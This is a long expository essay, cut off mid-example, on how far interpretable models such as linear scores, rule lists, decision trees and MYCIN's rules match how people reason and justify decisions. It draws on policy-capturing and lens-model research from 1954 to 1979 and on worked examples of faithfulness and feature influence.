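# How far interpretable models match the way people reason and justify decisions

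## What it means for a model to be interpretable and to match human reasoning

A model is interpretable if a person can read the whole formula or set of rules it uses to make predictions or decisions. The usual examples are small scoring formulas, lists of if-then rules and short decision trees. Researchers contrast them with black boxes, such as large neural networks, whose calculations are too numerous and tangled for anyone to follow. Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a kind of weighted sum, and gives interpretability as one reason.

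A model that a person can read may not resemble the way people reach decisions. Its contents also may not count as a justification, meaning reasons that someone offers to others to support a conclusion and that stay open to challenge and revision.

### Scores, rules, trees and additive models

A linear score multiplies each fact of a case by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With facts x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the total is

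s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the answer is yes when s reaches the threshold. A yes-or-no fact enters as 1 or 0, so its weight is simply the number of points it earns. Logistic regression passes the same kind of sum through an S-shaped curve to turn it into a probability. An additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve, so that the total becomes f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Risk might then climb steeply with age up to a point and level off afterwards, which a single weight cannot express, but age still makes its contribution without regard to the other facts.

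*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes the common forms of rule-based models. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the decision. In a decision tree, each answer to a question leads to another question or to a decision, so every path from top to bottom amounts to an if-then rule. An m-of-n rule applies when at least m of its n conditions hold.

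None of these forms guarantees that a person can follow the model. Lipton's strictest test, simulatability, requires that a person be able to work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time, given the inputs and the model's parameters. A score based on thousands of facts fails this test, as does a very long rule list or a very deep tree, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than any of these. A tree may contain hundreds of questions but use only a handful for any one case, so a single decision can be easy to trace even when nobody could understand the whole model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies Lipton's test and limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that they can meet it.

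Even a short formula can be easy to compute but hard to understand. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Anyone can read the weight, but its meaning for vaccination depends on which other facts the modeller included.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

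An explanation of a model is faithful if it correctly states what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. People easily confuse the two, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urges researchers to keep them apart. The worst case it describes is a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but wrong explanation, believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning, and acts on that belief. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, or whether the explanation helps someone do what they set out to do, as a third quality.

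People who read a model's stated reasoning are poor at detecting when it is unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed participants the step-by-step text that some AI models write before they answer, and asked which steps had influenced later ones. The researchers had determined the correct answers by changing steps and measuring what happened. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

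A linear score seems to avoid this problem because it shows the formula it uses. That is a large part of why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, favors them. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. They point out that people also considered attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight some words above others, inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on this. Anyone can check a score with three weights by hand in a minute, but the check confirms only that the arithmetic is as stated, and most readers infer more than that from a list of weights.

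### The claim that interpretable models reason as people do

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) goes well beyond equating interpretability with readability. It says that certain families of model are considered interpretable because their "internal representations and decision mechanisms align with human reasoning". On this account, weighted models correspond to the way people attribute an outcome to its causes, rule models to deduction, and models that compare a new case with stored ones to reasoning by analogy. The passage draws these pairings from the formal definitions of the models and cites no study of how people reason.

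*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) takes the opposite view, concluding that "interpretability by itself does not imply alignment with human decision-making". It reports interviews in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some participants awarded points to each patient, much as a linear score does. But one treated having two dependants as no different from having one. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, so its weight depended on the other facts. Another first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then, while thinking aloud, came to see them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant.

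Part of the disagreement comes from the word "align", which can mean at least three things:

- The model and the person give the same decisions on the same cases.
- They reach those decisions by the same process, using the same facts in the same way.
- They offer the same kind of reasons when someone asks why.

A model can match people's judgments, the process by which they reach them, or the reasons they give, and evidence for one kind of match is weak evidence for the others. The psychologist Paul Hoffman argued long ago that a formula can predict a clinician's judgments without revealing how the clinician thinks. Lipton points out that people may decide in one way and explain their decisions in another, so a model could match what doctors say about their decisions without matching how they make them.

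### Eight patients and two rules

The three can differ even in a model small enough to work out in one's head. In an invented example with no medical basis, a clinic gives a patient 4 points for an abnormal heart trace, 3 for chest pain and 2 for being over 65, and refers anyone with 5 or more points to a cardiologist. The three yes-or-no signs combine to give eight kinds of patient.

| Abnormal trace | Chest pain | Over 65 | Points | Signs present | Decision |
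|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 | do not refer |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 1 | do not refer |
| no | yes | no | 3 | 1 | do not refer |
| yes | no | no | 4 | 1 | do not refer |
| no | yes | yes | 5 | 2 | refer |
| yes | no | yes | 6 | 2 | refer |
| yes | yes | no | 7 | 2 | refer |
| yes | yes | yes | 9 | 3 | refer |

Every patient with two or more signs reaches 5 points, and no patient with only one sign does. The score therefore makes the same decisions as the simpler rule of referring any patient with at least two signs. A computer that adds points and a nurse who counts signs will always agree on whom to refer, even though they follow different procedures.

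Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of whether an explanation is faithful rest on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They set out the assumption but leave the debate over its merits for later. It follows that a method of explanation is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. By that standard, reading the weights off the clinic's score is unfaithful, because the same method applied to a score of one point per sign, with a threshold of 2, would explain identical decisions differently. Yet the clinic's computer does add up those weights. Whether the explanation is faithful therefore depends on whether "what the model computed" means the sum or the decision.

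The same thing happens with decision trees, and on real data. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that returns yes only when two conditions both hold. One tree checks the first condition and then the second, and another checks them in reverse. The trees always make the same decisions, but a standard measure of importance ranks the two conditions differently in each. To see how common such equivalent trees are, McTavish and colleagues collected all the near-best small trees for several datasets. For one that records whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, they found about 12,800 trees on average, but only about 2,100 after merging those that always make the same decisions. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast way to check whether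 two trees are equivalent. It compares the paths in one tree with those in the other, and the trees are equivalent if no case could follow a path in each to different decisions.

The question at the top of such a tree is often neither the most important one nor the one a sensible person would ask first, though a reader may well conclude that it is. In the clinic, a tree that starts with the heart trace cannot continue until the trace comes back from the laboratory, even for a 70-year-old patient with chest pain, whom the clinic will refer whatever the trace shows.

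### How much each sign counts

A doctor at the clinic might explain a referral by saying that the trace counted twice as much as age. This correctly describes the formula, which gives the trace 4 and age 2. We can test whether it also describes the decisions by switching one sign on and off while holding the other two fixed. Switching the trace changes the outcome when the patient has exactly one of the other two signs, which is two of the four possible combinations. Chest pain and age also change the outcome in two of four, so by this test all three signs count equally.

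*Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices* (Kulynych and Troncoso, 2017) applies this count to machine-learning models in general. The count comes from the study of weighted voting, where a member with more votes does not always have more power to swing the result. Each sign in the clinic has an index of one half, and would keep it even if the weights were far more uneven. Giving 4.9 points to the trace, 4.9 to chest pain and 0.2 to age would produce the same eight decisions.

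Moving the threshold, on the other hand, changes a great deal while the weights stay where they are.

| Refer at | Trace changes the outcome | Chest pain changes the outcome | Age changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 points | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 7 points | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

At a threshold of 7 points, the clinic refers only patients with both an abnormal trace and chest pain. Age still adds 2 points, but it can no longer change whether anyone is referred. The trace doesn't count twice as much as age in this sense at any of the three thresholds.

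The points are misleading in the same way for a single case. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace and no chest pain has 6 points, 4 of them from the trace. The referral still depended equally on age and the trace, because without either one the total would fall below the required 5.

This example has limits. The count treats all combinations as equally common, which Kulynych and Troncoso say is seldom true of real cases. If every patient at the clinic has chest pain, 30% are over 65 and 10% have an abnormal trace, then the trace makes the difference for the 70% who are younger, and age makes the difference for the 90% whose trace is normal. Age now matters more often, even though it has half the points. The gap between weight and influence also arises partly because the facts are yes-or-no. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015) proves that for facts measured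 on a continuous scale, its own measure of influence ranks them in the same order as the size of their weights, although it doesn't prove that twice the weight means twice the influence. Finally, the weights would matter to patients if the clinic used the totals to decide whom the cardiologist sees first.

### What a doctor might say instead

A doctor could describe the decision by saying, "She has an abnormal trace and she is over 65. With either one alone, we would not have referred her." This description is faithful to the decisions without using weights, and a colleague can tell from it which facts to check.

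*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined clinic that uses a fixed score to decide which patients get a fast referral. The score gives 1 point each for an abnormal heart trace and a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), gives half a point for age over 65, and subtracts 1 point for a clear cause outside the heart. Patients with at least 2 points qualify. When a physician asks why a patient qualified, the nurse names the trace and the troponin. The physician can then ask what would reverse the decision and get a definite answer, whereas a chatbot in the same clinic replies that it depends on the overall picture. The paper concludes that the score supports accountable justification because staff can inspect, predict and contest it. The nurse's answer is better than the paper notes. She left out that the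 patient was also over 65, which added half a point but, as checking all sixteen combinations shows, can never change a decision under this score.

The doctor's reply is what a colleague would want as a first answer. The colleague in the invented clinic might then ask whether the abnormal trace is new or has looked the same for ten years, or whether the chest pain started when the patient fell off a ladder. The score doesn't include either fact. The colleague might also ask why two signs should be enough for a referral, and why chest pain in a patient over 65 should lead to the same referral as chest pain with an abnormal trace. To answer that, the doctor has to discuss the heart and what happens to patients the clinic sends home.

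## Linear formulas as descriptions of expert judgment, 1954 to 1979

Psychologists began comparing formulas with experts to find out which predicted better. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same information, and the formulas generally did better. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that he still could not find a study in which clinicians had done better when both used the same coded facts.

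In one of his own comparisons, Dawes studied graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. He measured accuracy by correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly in step with outcomes and 0 when they show no such relation. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated .19 with the ratings professors gave the same students some years later. A weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated .38 with the professors' ratings. Both correlations are low, and the committee's is based on only 23 students.

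A formula like this takes its weights from what happened to the students, so its success is no evidence of how professors think. But a researcher can instead fit a formula to the committee's ratings, and then the weights estimate how much each fact mattered to the committee. Dawes found the idea in a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who suggested using linear formulas to analyze what was on a corn judge's mind. By the 1960s psychologists had fitted such formulas to the judgments of many kinds of clinician, and some had come to believe that clinicians really do add up weighted facts.

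### Policy capturing

Researchers call this technique policy capturing. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, illustrate it with a study of bail decisions by 81 British judges. The researchers read legal guidelines, interviewed judges and watched hearings to learn which facts might matter. They chose nine, such as the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's community ties, and wrote 41 imaginary cases that varied these facts. Each judge decided every case by granting bail, granting it with conditions or ordering custody. Seven of the cases were repeats, which showed how consistent each judge was, and the researchers held back another seven to test the fitted models. Afterwards the judges ranked the facts by importance.

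Traditionally, the researcher then runs a separate regression for each judge. Its prediction, J′, is a weighted sum of the facts plus a constant, and the weights minimize the total squared difference between J′ and the actual judgment J over all the cases. The correlation between J′ and J measures how well the formula fits that judge. The researcher can then compare one judge's weights with another's, or with the judge's own description of those weights.

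The formulas often matched experts' judgments closely. Kenneth Hammond, who brought the method to clinical judgment in 1955, used ten clinicians' estimates of the intelligence of 78 patients, based on inkblot tests. He fitted a formula to each clinician's estimates for 39 of the patients and used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between the predicted and actual estimates was .85. By 1964 Hammond and his colleagues were calling the clinicians' inferences nearly identical with multiple regression "both in function and in content".

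### The lens model equation

Hammond took his framework from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception. A clinician cannot observe a patient's intelligence directly and has to infer it from imperfect signs, which Brunswik pictured as a lens between the observer and the thing observed. The researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the true outcome from the signs, and another that predicts the clinician's judgment from the same signs. The lens model equation then relates the clinician's accuracy to these two formulas:

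rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the true outcomes and the linear formula that best predicts them.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the linear formula that best predicts them.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and is high when the judge relies on the facts roughly as one should.
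- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge has noticed something true that a weighted sum misses.

Policy capturing needs only Rₛ, which makes it useful when nobody can say what the right answer was, as in bail decisions. But Rₛ can fall below 1 because the judge combines the facts in a way that no weighted sum can match, or because the judge gives different answers to the same case on different days.

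### Hoffman's two judges of intelligence

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, dealt with this problem by having people judge the same cases twice. Two of them, Judges 15 and 18, each rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine items of information, then rated them again several days later. Hoffman used the agreement between a judge's two sets of ratings as the measure of that judge's reliability. No formula can predict random variation in a judge's ratings, so he corrected each formula's fit for that variation, in effect dividing the fit by the square root of the judge's reliability.

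| | Judge 15 | Judge 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the linear formula | .948 | .829 |
| Reliability of the judge | .876 | .836 |
| Fit after correction | 1.00+ | .907 |
| Consistent variation left unexplained | almost none | 17.7% |

For Judge 15, the division gives about 1.01. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the estimate of reliability must have been a little low. Hoffman concluded that a weighted sum accounts for practically all the consistent variation in Judge 15's ratings but fits Judge 18's less well.

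He also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the items of information according to their importance. To compare these points with the formula he needed something better than ordinary regression weights, which can be badly misleading when the facts overlap. Suppose someone's judgments correlate .4 with one fact and 0 with another, and the two facts correlate .707 with each other. Regression gives the second fact a weight of −.566, and would do so even if the judge had never seen it. Hoffman therefore calculated a relative weight for each fact,

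wᵢ = βᵢrᵢ / R²

where βᵢ is the regression weight when all the variables are on a common scale, rᵢ is the fact's own correlation with the judgments and R is the fit of the whole formula. The relative weights add up to 1, and in this example the second fact gets 0.

Judge 18's points agreed closely with the relative weights, but Judge 15's differed greatly from them on three of the nine items. Judge 15 therefore gave the worse account of his own weights, even though the formula fitted his judgments almost perfectly. Hoffman offered the two judges as illustrations, and two people are too few to establish a general rule. But they show that a formula can reproduce someone's judgments even when its weights differ from that person's account of what mattered.

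Judge 15 may still have had insight despite the discrepancy. Putting numbers on one's own habits is an unusual task, and people do better when researchers make it easier. Dhami and Mumpower describe later experiments by Reilly and Doherty in which participants were quite successful at picking out their own weights from several sets, even though earlier studies had found that people could not state their weights accurately.

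### Psychologist D

Hoffman's other example is a counselling psychologist, D, who judged how sociable people were from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. D said he looked for an overall pattern. To rate someone highly sociable, he wanted at least two or three of the scores for exhibitionism, dominance and heterosexuality to be well above average, with abasement average or low. He treated the other four scores as two pairs, and paid attention to a pair mainly when both scores were extreme.

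Psychologists call this kind of judgment configural, because what one fact means depends on the others. Hoffman turned D's description into a formula by multiplying the two scores in each pair, applying a curve that played down scores near the average, and using regression to find the weights. The formula correlated .88 with D's ratings, explaining 77% of the variance, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated .91, explaining 83%. D also overestimated how much both pairs counted. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted that it was reckless to conclude this from one person.

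The comparison is also weaker evidence against D's description than it seems. D required at least two or three of three scores to be high, which is an m-of-n rule, and Hoffman's formula does not count high scores. The .88 therefore depends as much on Hoffman's translation as on the accuracy of D's description. D also said that a high score for exhibitionism offsets a high score for abasement, as it would in a weighted sum.

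### What Hoffman meant by "paramorphic"

Hoffman described formulas like his as "paramorphic", a word he borrowed from mineralogy, and didn't claim that D was adding up scores. Chemical analysis finds calcium carbonate in both calcite and aragonite, but the way the crystals transmit light shows that their structures differ. When aragonite slowly turns into calcite, keeping its composition but changing its structure, mineralogists call the result a paramorph. Hoffman compared a formula for someone's judgments to the chemical analysis, which is correct and useful for predicting other results but doesn't describe the structure.

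He made the same point with algebra. Suppose that someone's judgments from two positive scores X and Y follow

J = X + Y

They also follow

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². With X = 3 and Y = 4, both give 7. As with the clinic's points and the nurse's count of signs, no collection of judgments could favor one procedure over the other. This did not trouble Hoffman, who thought that a scientific model need not resemble some "actual" state of affairs inside the judge.

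Dawes later used "paramorphic" in a stronger sense, for a model that simulates a judge who does not compute a weighted average. Hoffman had written only that nobody knows how completely or accurately the formula represents the underlying process. The judgments support only Hoffman's weaker claim, since they cannot rule out that some people do compute a weighted average.

### Why a weighted sum fits people who do not add

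The algebra might seem a special case, since few people take square roots of sums of squares. But a weighted sum also comes close to rules that are not equivalent to it at all. Take a judge who says yes only when two signs are both present. The signs are independent and each is present half the time, so the four possible cases are equally common. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the best linear formula is

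J′ = −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

| First sign | Second sign | Judge | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | −0.25 |
| absent | present | 0 | 0.25 |
| present | absent | 0 | 0.25 |
| present | present | 1 | 0.75 |

The variance is 3/16 for the judge's answers and 1/8 for the formula's predictions, so the formula explains two thirds of the variance. The square root of two thirds is about .82, close to the uncorrected fit for Judge 18. If we count any prediction above 0.5 as a yes, the formula matches all four of the judge's decisions. Yet it adds half a point for each sign on its own, while the judge gives no credit for one sign without the other.

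A weighted sum fits even better when the facts are rated on a scale. If a judge rates two qualities from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings, a weighted sum of the ratings correlates .95 with the products when all 25 combinations are equally common. A correlation in the .80s or .90s is therefore weak evidence that a judge adds. Hoffman's corrected figure for Judge 15 is much stronger evidence, because it leaves hardly any consistent variation in the judgments for another rule to explain.

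Dawes and his colleague Corrigan had pointed out this robustness in 1974. They argued that linear formulas work well when the facts are conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher value on any one of them points toward a higher outcome whatever the values of the others. Dawes cites an experiment in which people learned to estimate the values of ellipses that varied in size, shape and grayness. The experimenters had set each value by multiplying these features in pairs and adding the three products, so the effect of each feature depended on the other two. The best weighted sum of the features still correlated .97 with the true values.

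The approximation is worse for some rules. If a judge requires three signs rather than two, and all eight combinations are equally common, the fit drops to .65. If a judge says yes when exactly one of two signs is present, the best linear formula gives both signs a weight of zero and cannot predict the judge's answers, because each sign favors a yes in half the cases and a no in the other half.

### Formulas that predict better than the judges behind them

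Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found that a formula derived from a clinician's ratings, which only added up test scores, usually predicted patients' diagnoses more accurately than the clinician did. He reanalyzed ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at 861 patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns across the scales, which an additive formula leaves out.

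Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then checked both the formula and the clinician against those diagnoses. The formula was more accurate for 25 of the 29 clinicians. When Goldberg built the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they did better than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons, so the result did not depend only on fitting and testing on the same patients.

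The lens model equation shows where the formula's advantage comes from. A formula applies its weights consistently, so its Rₛ is 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is G · Rₑ. Goldberg's averages over all the patients were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. For the typical clinician, the first term is .68 × .46 × .77 = .24 and the second is about .05. For the formula, accuracy is .68 × .46 = .31. Replacing the clinician with the formula therefore gains .07 on the first term but loses the .05 that came from knowledge a weighted sum can't express. The average improvement was about .03. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, which removes much of the inconsistency, the averaged rating (.35) was slightly more accurate than the formula fitted to it (.33).

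A natural explanation is that the formula captures the clinician's real policy and removes the error. Goldberg quotes two psychologists who held that people form correct strategies and then fail to follow them consistently. Dawes saw that if the clinician's weights mattered, a formula using them should beat one with arbitrary weights. He and Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas for each of five studies, choosing the weights at random except for their direction, which they kept correct. They also tried giving every fact the same weight.

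| What people predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights fitted to the judges, and equal weights did better in every study. So we can't infer that a formula has a judge's weights because it predicts better than the judge. Quite different weights can give similar totals. For example, if two facts X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80, even though the first formula gives Y twice the weight of X and the second does the opposite.

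The formulas still needed someone who knew which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and Dawes thought the judges' expertise lay in that knowledge. In one study he cites, doctors described biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features they had recorded did.

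Dawes knew of only one published case in which experts outperformed the formulas fitted to their judgments. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which firms would go bankrupt, and the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, against 72% for their formulas. Goldberg reanalyzed the data after rescaling some very skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the formulas then outperformed the officers they were fitted to. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, so neither the officers nor their formulas made the best use of the accounts.

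All this suggests that a linear model can be useful even if experts don't think in weighted sums. Dawes also made an ethical argument for using such models. He overheard a young woman complain that it was "horribly unfair" for a university to reject her on the basis of numbers, without an interview, and ask how the university could tell what she was like. He writes that it could not, and that an interview would not have helped. He adds that making exceptions for special talent means rejecting someone with a higher score who might have had a talent that nobody checked.

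This does justify using the formula, but the justification rests on the formula's record of accuracy, so it would equally justify a formula too complicated for anyone to read. It also doesn't explain why grades and test scores should count for as much as they do. Because equal or random weights do as well as fitted ones, the exact weights are hard to defend to the applicant on grounds of accuracy.

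### Regression against thinking aloud

Some researchers tried to study the reasoning process directly. Benjamin Kleinmuntz asked clinical psychologists and neurologists to think aloud into a tape recorder as they made diagnoses, then wrote computer programs to simulate their reasoning. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) describes these programs as branching sequences, or trees. Regression studies, meanwhile, had found little evidence that judges did more than add up separate pieces of information. Slovic thought it unclear whether the judges in those studies really did little else or whether regression was poor at detecting more complex reasoning.

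To find out, he gave two stockbrokers 128 imaginary companies, each described by 11 either-or facts such as high or low dividend yield, and asked how strongly they would recommend the stock. He chose the combinations so that he could measure the effects of pairs of facts as well as single facts. Single facts accounted for about 72% of the variance in Broker A's ratings, and combinations of facts for only 7%. For Broker B the figures were 80% and 5%. By these figures, both brokers' ratings look close to linear.

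But variance depends on the square of each effect, so it makes modest effects look tiny. When Slovic instead measured how far each fact or combination moved the average rating, combinations made up 27% of the total for Broker A and 19% for Broker B. The choice of measure also affected how well the brokers seemed to know what influenced their ratings. Broker A's account of what mattered to him agreed closely with the second measure and Broker B's agreed less well, but both were far from the shares of variance. Hoffman's comparison of stated and fitted weights may also depend on the choice of measure.

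A linear formula would have missed how Broker A used dividend yield. His average rating was nearly the same for companies with high and low yields, so the formula would have given yield almost no weight. But he preferred a high yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising. Slovic showed him a graph of this pattern and asked him to explain it. The broker replied that a good dividend compensates for poor earnings when margins fall. When margins rise, he said, a promising company usually puts its money into growth, so a large dividend suggests that the outlook is less good than it seems. He may have worked this out only after he saw the graph, but his explanation still gave other brokers reasoning they could dispute, which a weight near zero would not have done.

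Thinking aloud also has a weakness. Kleinmuntz's programs reproduced what the clinicians said, which may not have included everything that affected the diagnosis. In 1979 Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz compared linear formulas with think-aloud programs and argued that they complement each other, since both can describe the same process at different levels of detail. This conclusion is reasonable if the aim is to predict judgments, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to infer a judge's reasons from the weights. For the judge who needed both signs, the formula is accurate on average but wrong about how much a single sign matters.

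Hammond later came to hold a similar view. In 1996 he admitted that he had overemphasized regression as a model of how people organize information, and said that the lens model does not require it. By then psychologists were also describing judgments with short rules that may use only one fact.

### What the clinicians had noticed

Later research drew on far more data about the accuracy of such judgments. *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, pooled lens model results from 249 task environments. According to Dhami and Mumpower, average achievement was .56, twice the figure for Goldberg's typical clinician. Diagnosing psychosis was evidently a hard task, so Goldberg's figures should not be taken to represent expert judgment in general. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses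 failed to correct properly for measurement error and other features of study design, which may have biased their conclusions about when formulas should replace judges. The size of the formulas' advantage is therefore less certain than the small, regular differences in Goldberg's results suggest.

The linear formulas for Meehl's 29 clinicians missed part of how the clinicians made their judgments. Meehl had expected skilled clinicians to outperform both trainees and formulas by reading patterns in the scores. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, looked for such patterns by adding one term to each clinician's formula, for how widely a patient's scores were scattered around that patient's average. If two scales carry equal weight, a weighted sum treats a patient who scores 70 on both the same as one who scores 90 and 50. A clinician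 who gives more weight to the worse score will consider the second patient more disturbed.

Twenty-five of the 29 clinicians showed this tendency, and it was stronger in the 13 staff psychologists than in the 16 trainees. The ordinary weights of the two groups hardly differed, so anyone comparing only the linear formulas would have concluded that training changed very little. But the new term explained only about one percentage point more of the variance in a typical clinician's ratings. The staff psychologists were also barely more accurate, with an average correlation of .285 against .281 for the trainees.

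In a second study, reported in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, Ganzach (1998) tested whether the tendency reflected anything true about the patients. This time he measured scatter separately for the scales linked to psychosis and those linked to neurosis. Goldberg had earlier found a weighted sum of five scales that more complicated rules had not improved on. Ganzach added the two measures of scatter to it, an idea he took from the clinicians' own ratings, and the formula's correlation with the actual diagnoses rose from .44 to .46 in one set of patients and from .41 to .45 in another.

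He attributes this to the diagnostic system of the time, in which one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, even without the others. A clinician who worried more about the patient with scores of 90 and 50 could have given a colleague this reason. The weighted sum predicts nearly as well, but its weights don't show the reason.

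## Expert systems that could show their rules but not justify them, 1975 to 1995

While psychologists were fitting formulas to experts' judgments, computer scientists began asking experts for their rules and writing those rules into programs, which became known as expert systems. The most famous was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules, which the programmers wrote with the help of doctors. One rule concludes that a bacterium is probably *Neisseria* if it is round and tests negative on a laboratory stain. Each such conclusion has a certainty factor, here .8, that indicates how strongly the evidence supports it.

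Several of MYCIN's rules can contribute to the same conclusion, so it is not a rule list. The program works backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It finds the rules that could settle the goal and checks their conditions. Any condition it cannot yet settle becomes a new goal, and this continues until it reaches a fact it has to get from the doctor.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

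MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history from within the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed, in LISP, MYCIN's programming language, the rule behind the program's current question. The group then realized that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second, HOW.

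Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is trying to use. The printout lists three conditions already established: the organism is gram-negative (the result of the stain), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with certainty .8 that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae family. If the doctor types WHY again, the program prints the next rule in the chain, which uses the category to identify the organism.

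HOW goes in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites another rule by number, with its certainty. When the doctor asks how it established the stain result, it cites the doctor's own answer to question 11.

These answers came from a record that MYCIN built during each consultation. For every goal, the record listed the questions the program had asked, the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. The program could also use this record to explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it cited the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and explained that the rule had failed because it required a round organism and this one was a rod.

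The display was faithful because MYCIN printed the same rules that it ran. The programmers had built every rule from a library of about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so nobody had to write a separate explanation that might later no longer match the rule. MYCIN's account of its control procedure was less certain to be faithful, because the explanation routines did not read the code that decided which rules to try. The programmers had built their understanding of that code into the routines, so a change to one would have required a matching change to the other.

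Scott and colleagues wrote that a system such as MYCIN "need not be a psychological model" of how a doctor reasons, but should use similar knowledge to reach similar answers. They thought that printing the rules would be enough explanation if the rules adequately showed why the program had acted.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, a member of the group, discovered how often that condition failed when he tried to teach from the rules. Formal evaluations had shown that MYCIN performed well, so he built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach its knowledge to medical students. In 1983 he published an analysis of why the rules were hard to teach, which the MYCIN group later reprinted. The main example in that analysis, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule that forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8.

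The medical reason for the rule has several steps:

- Tetracycline binds to calcium and settles in a child's growing bones and teeth.
- It permanently discolors the teeth.
- This is an undesirable change to the body.
- The doctor should therefore choose a different drug.

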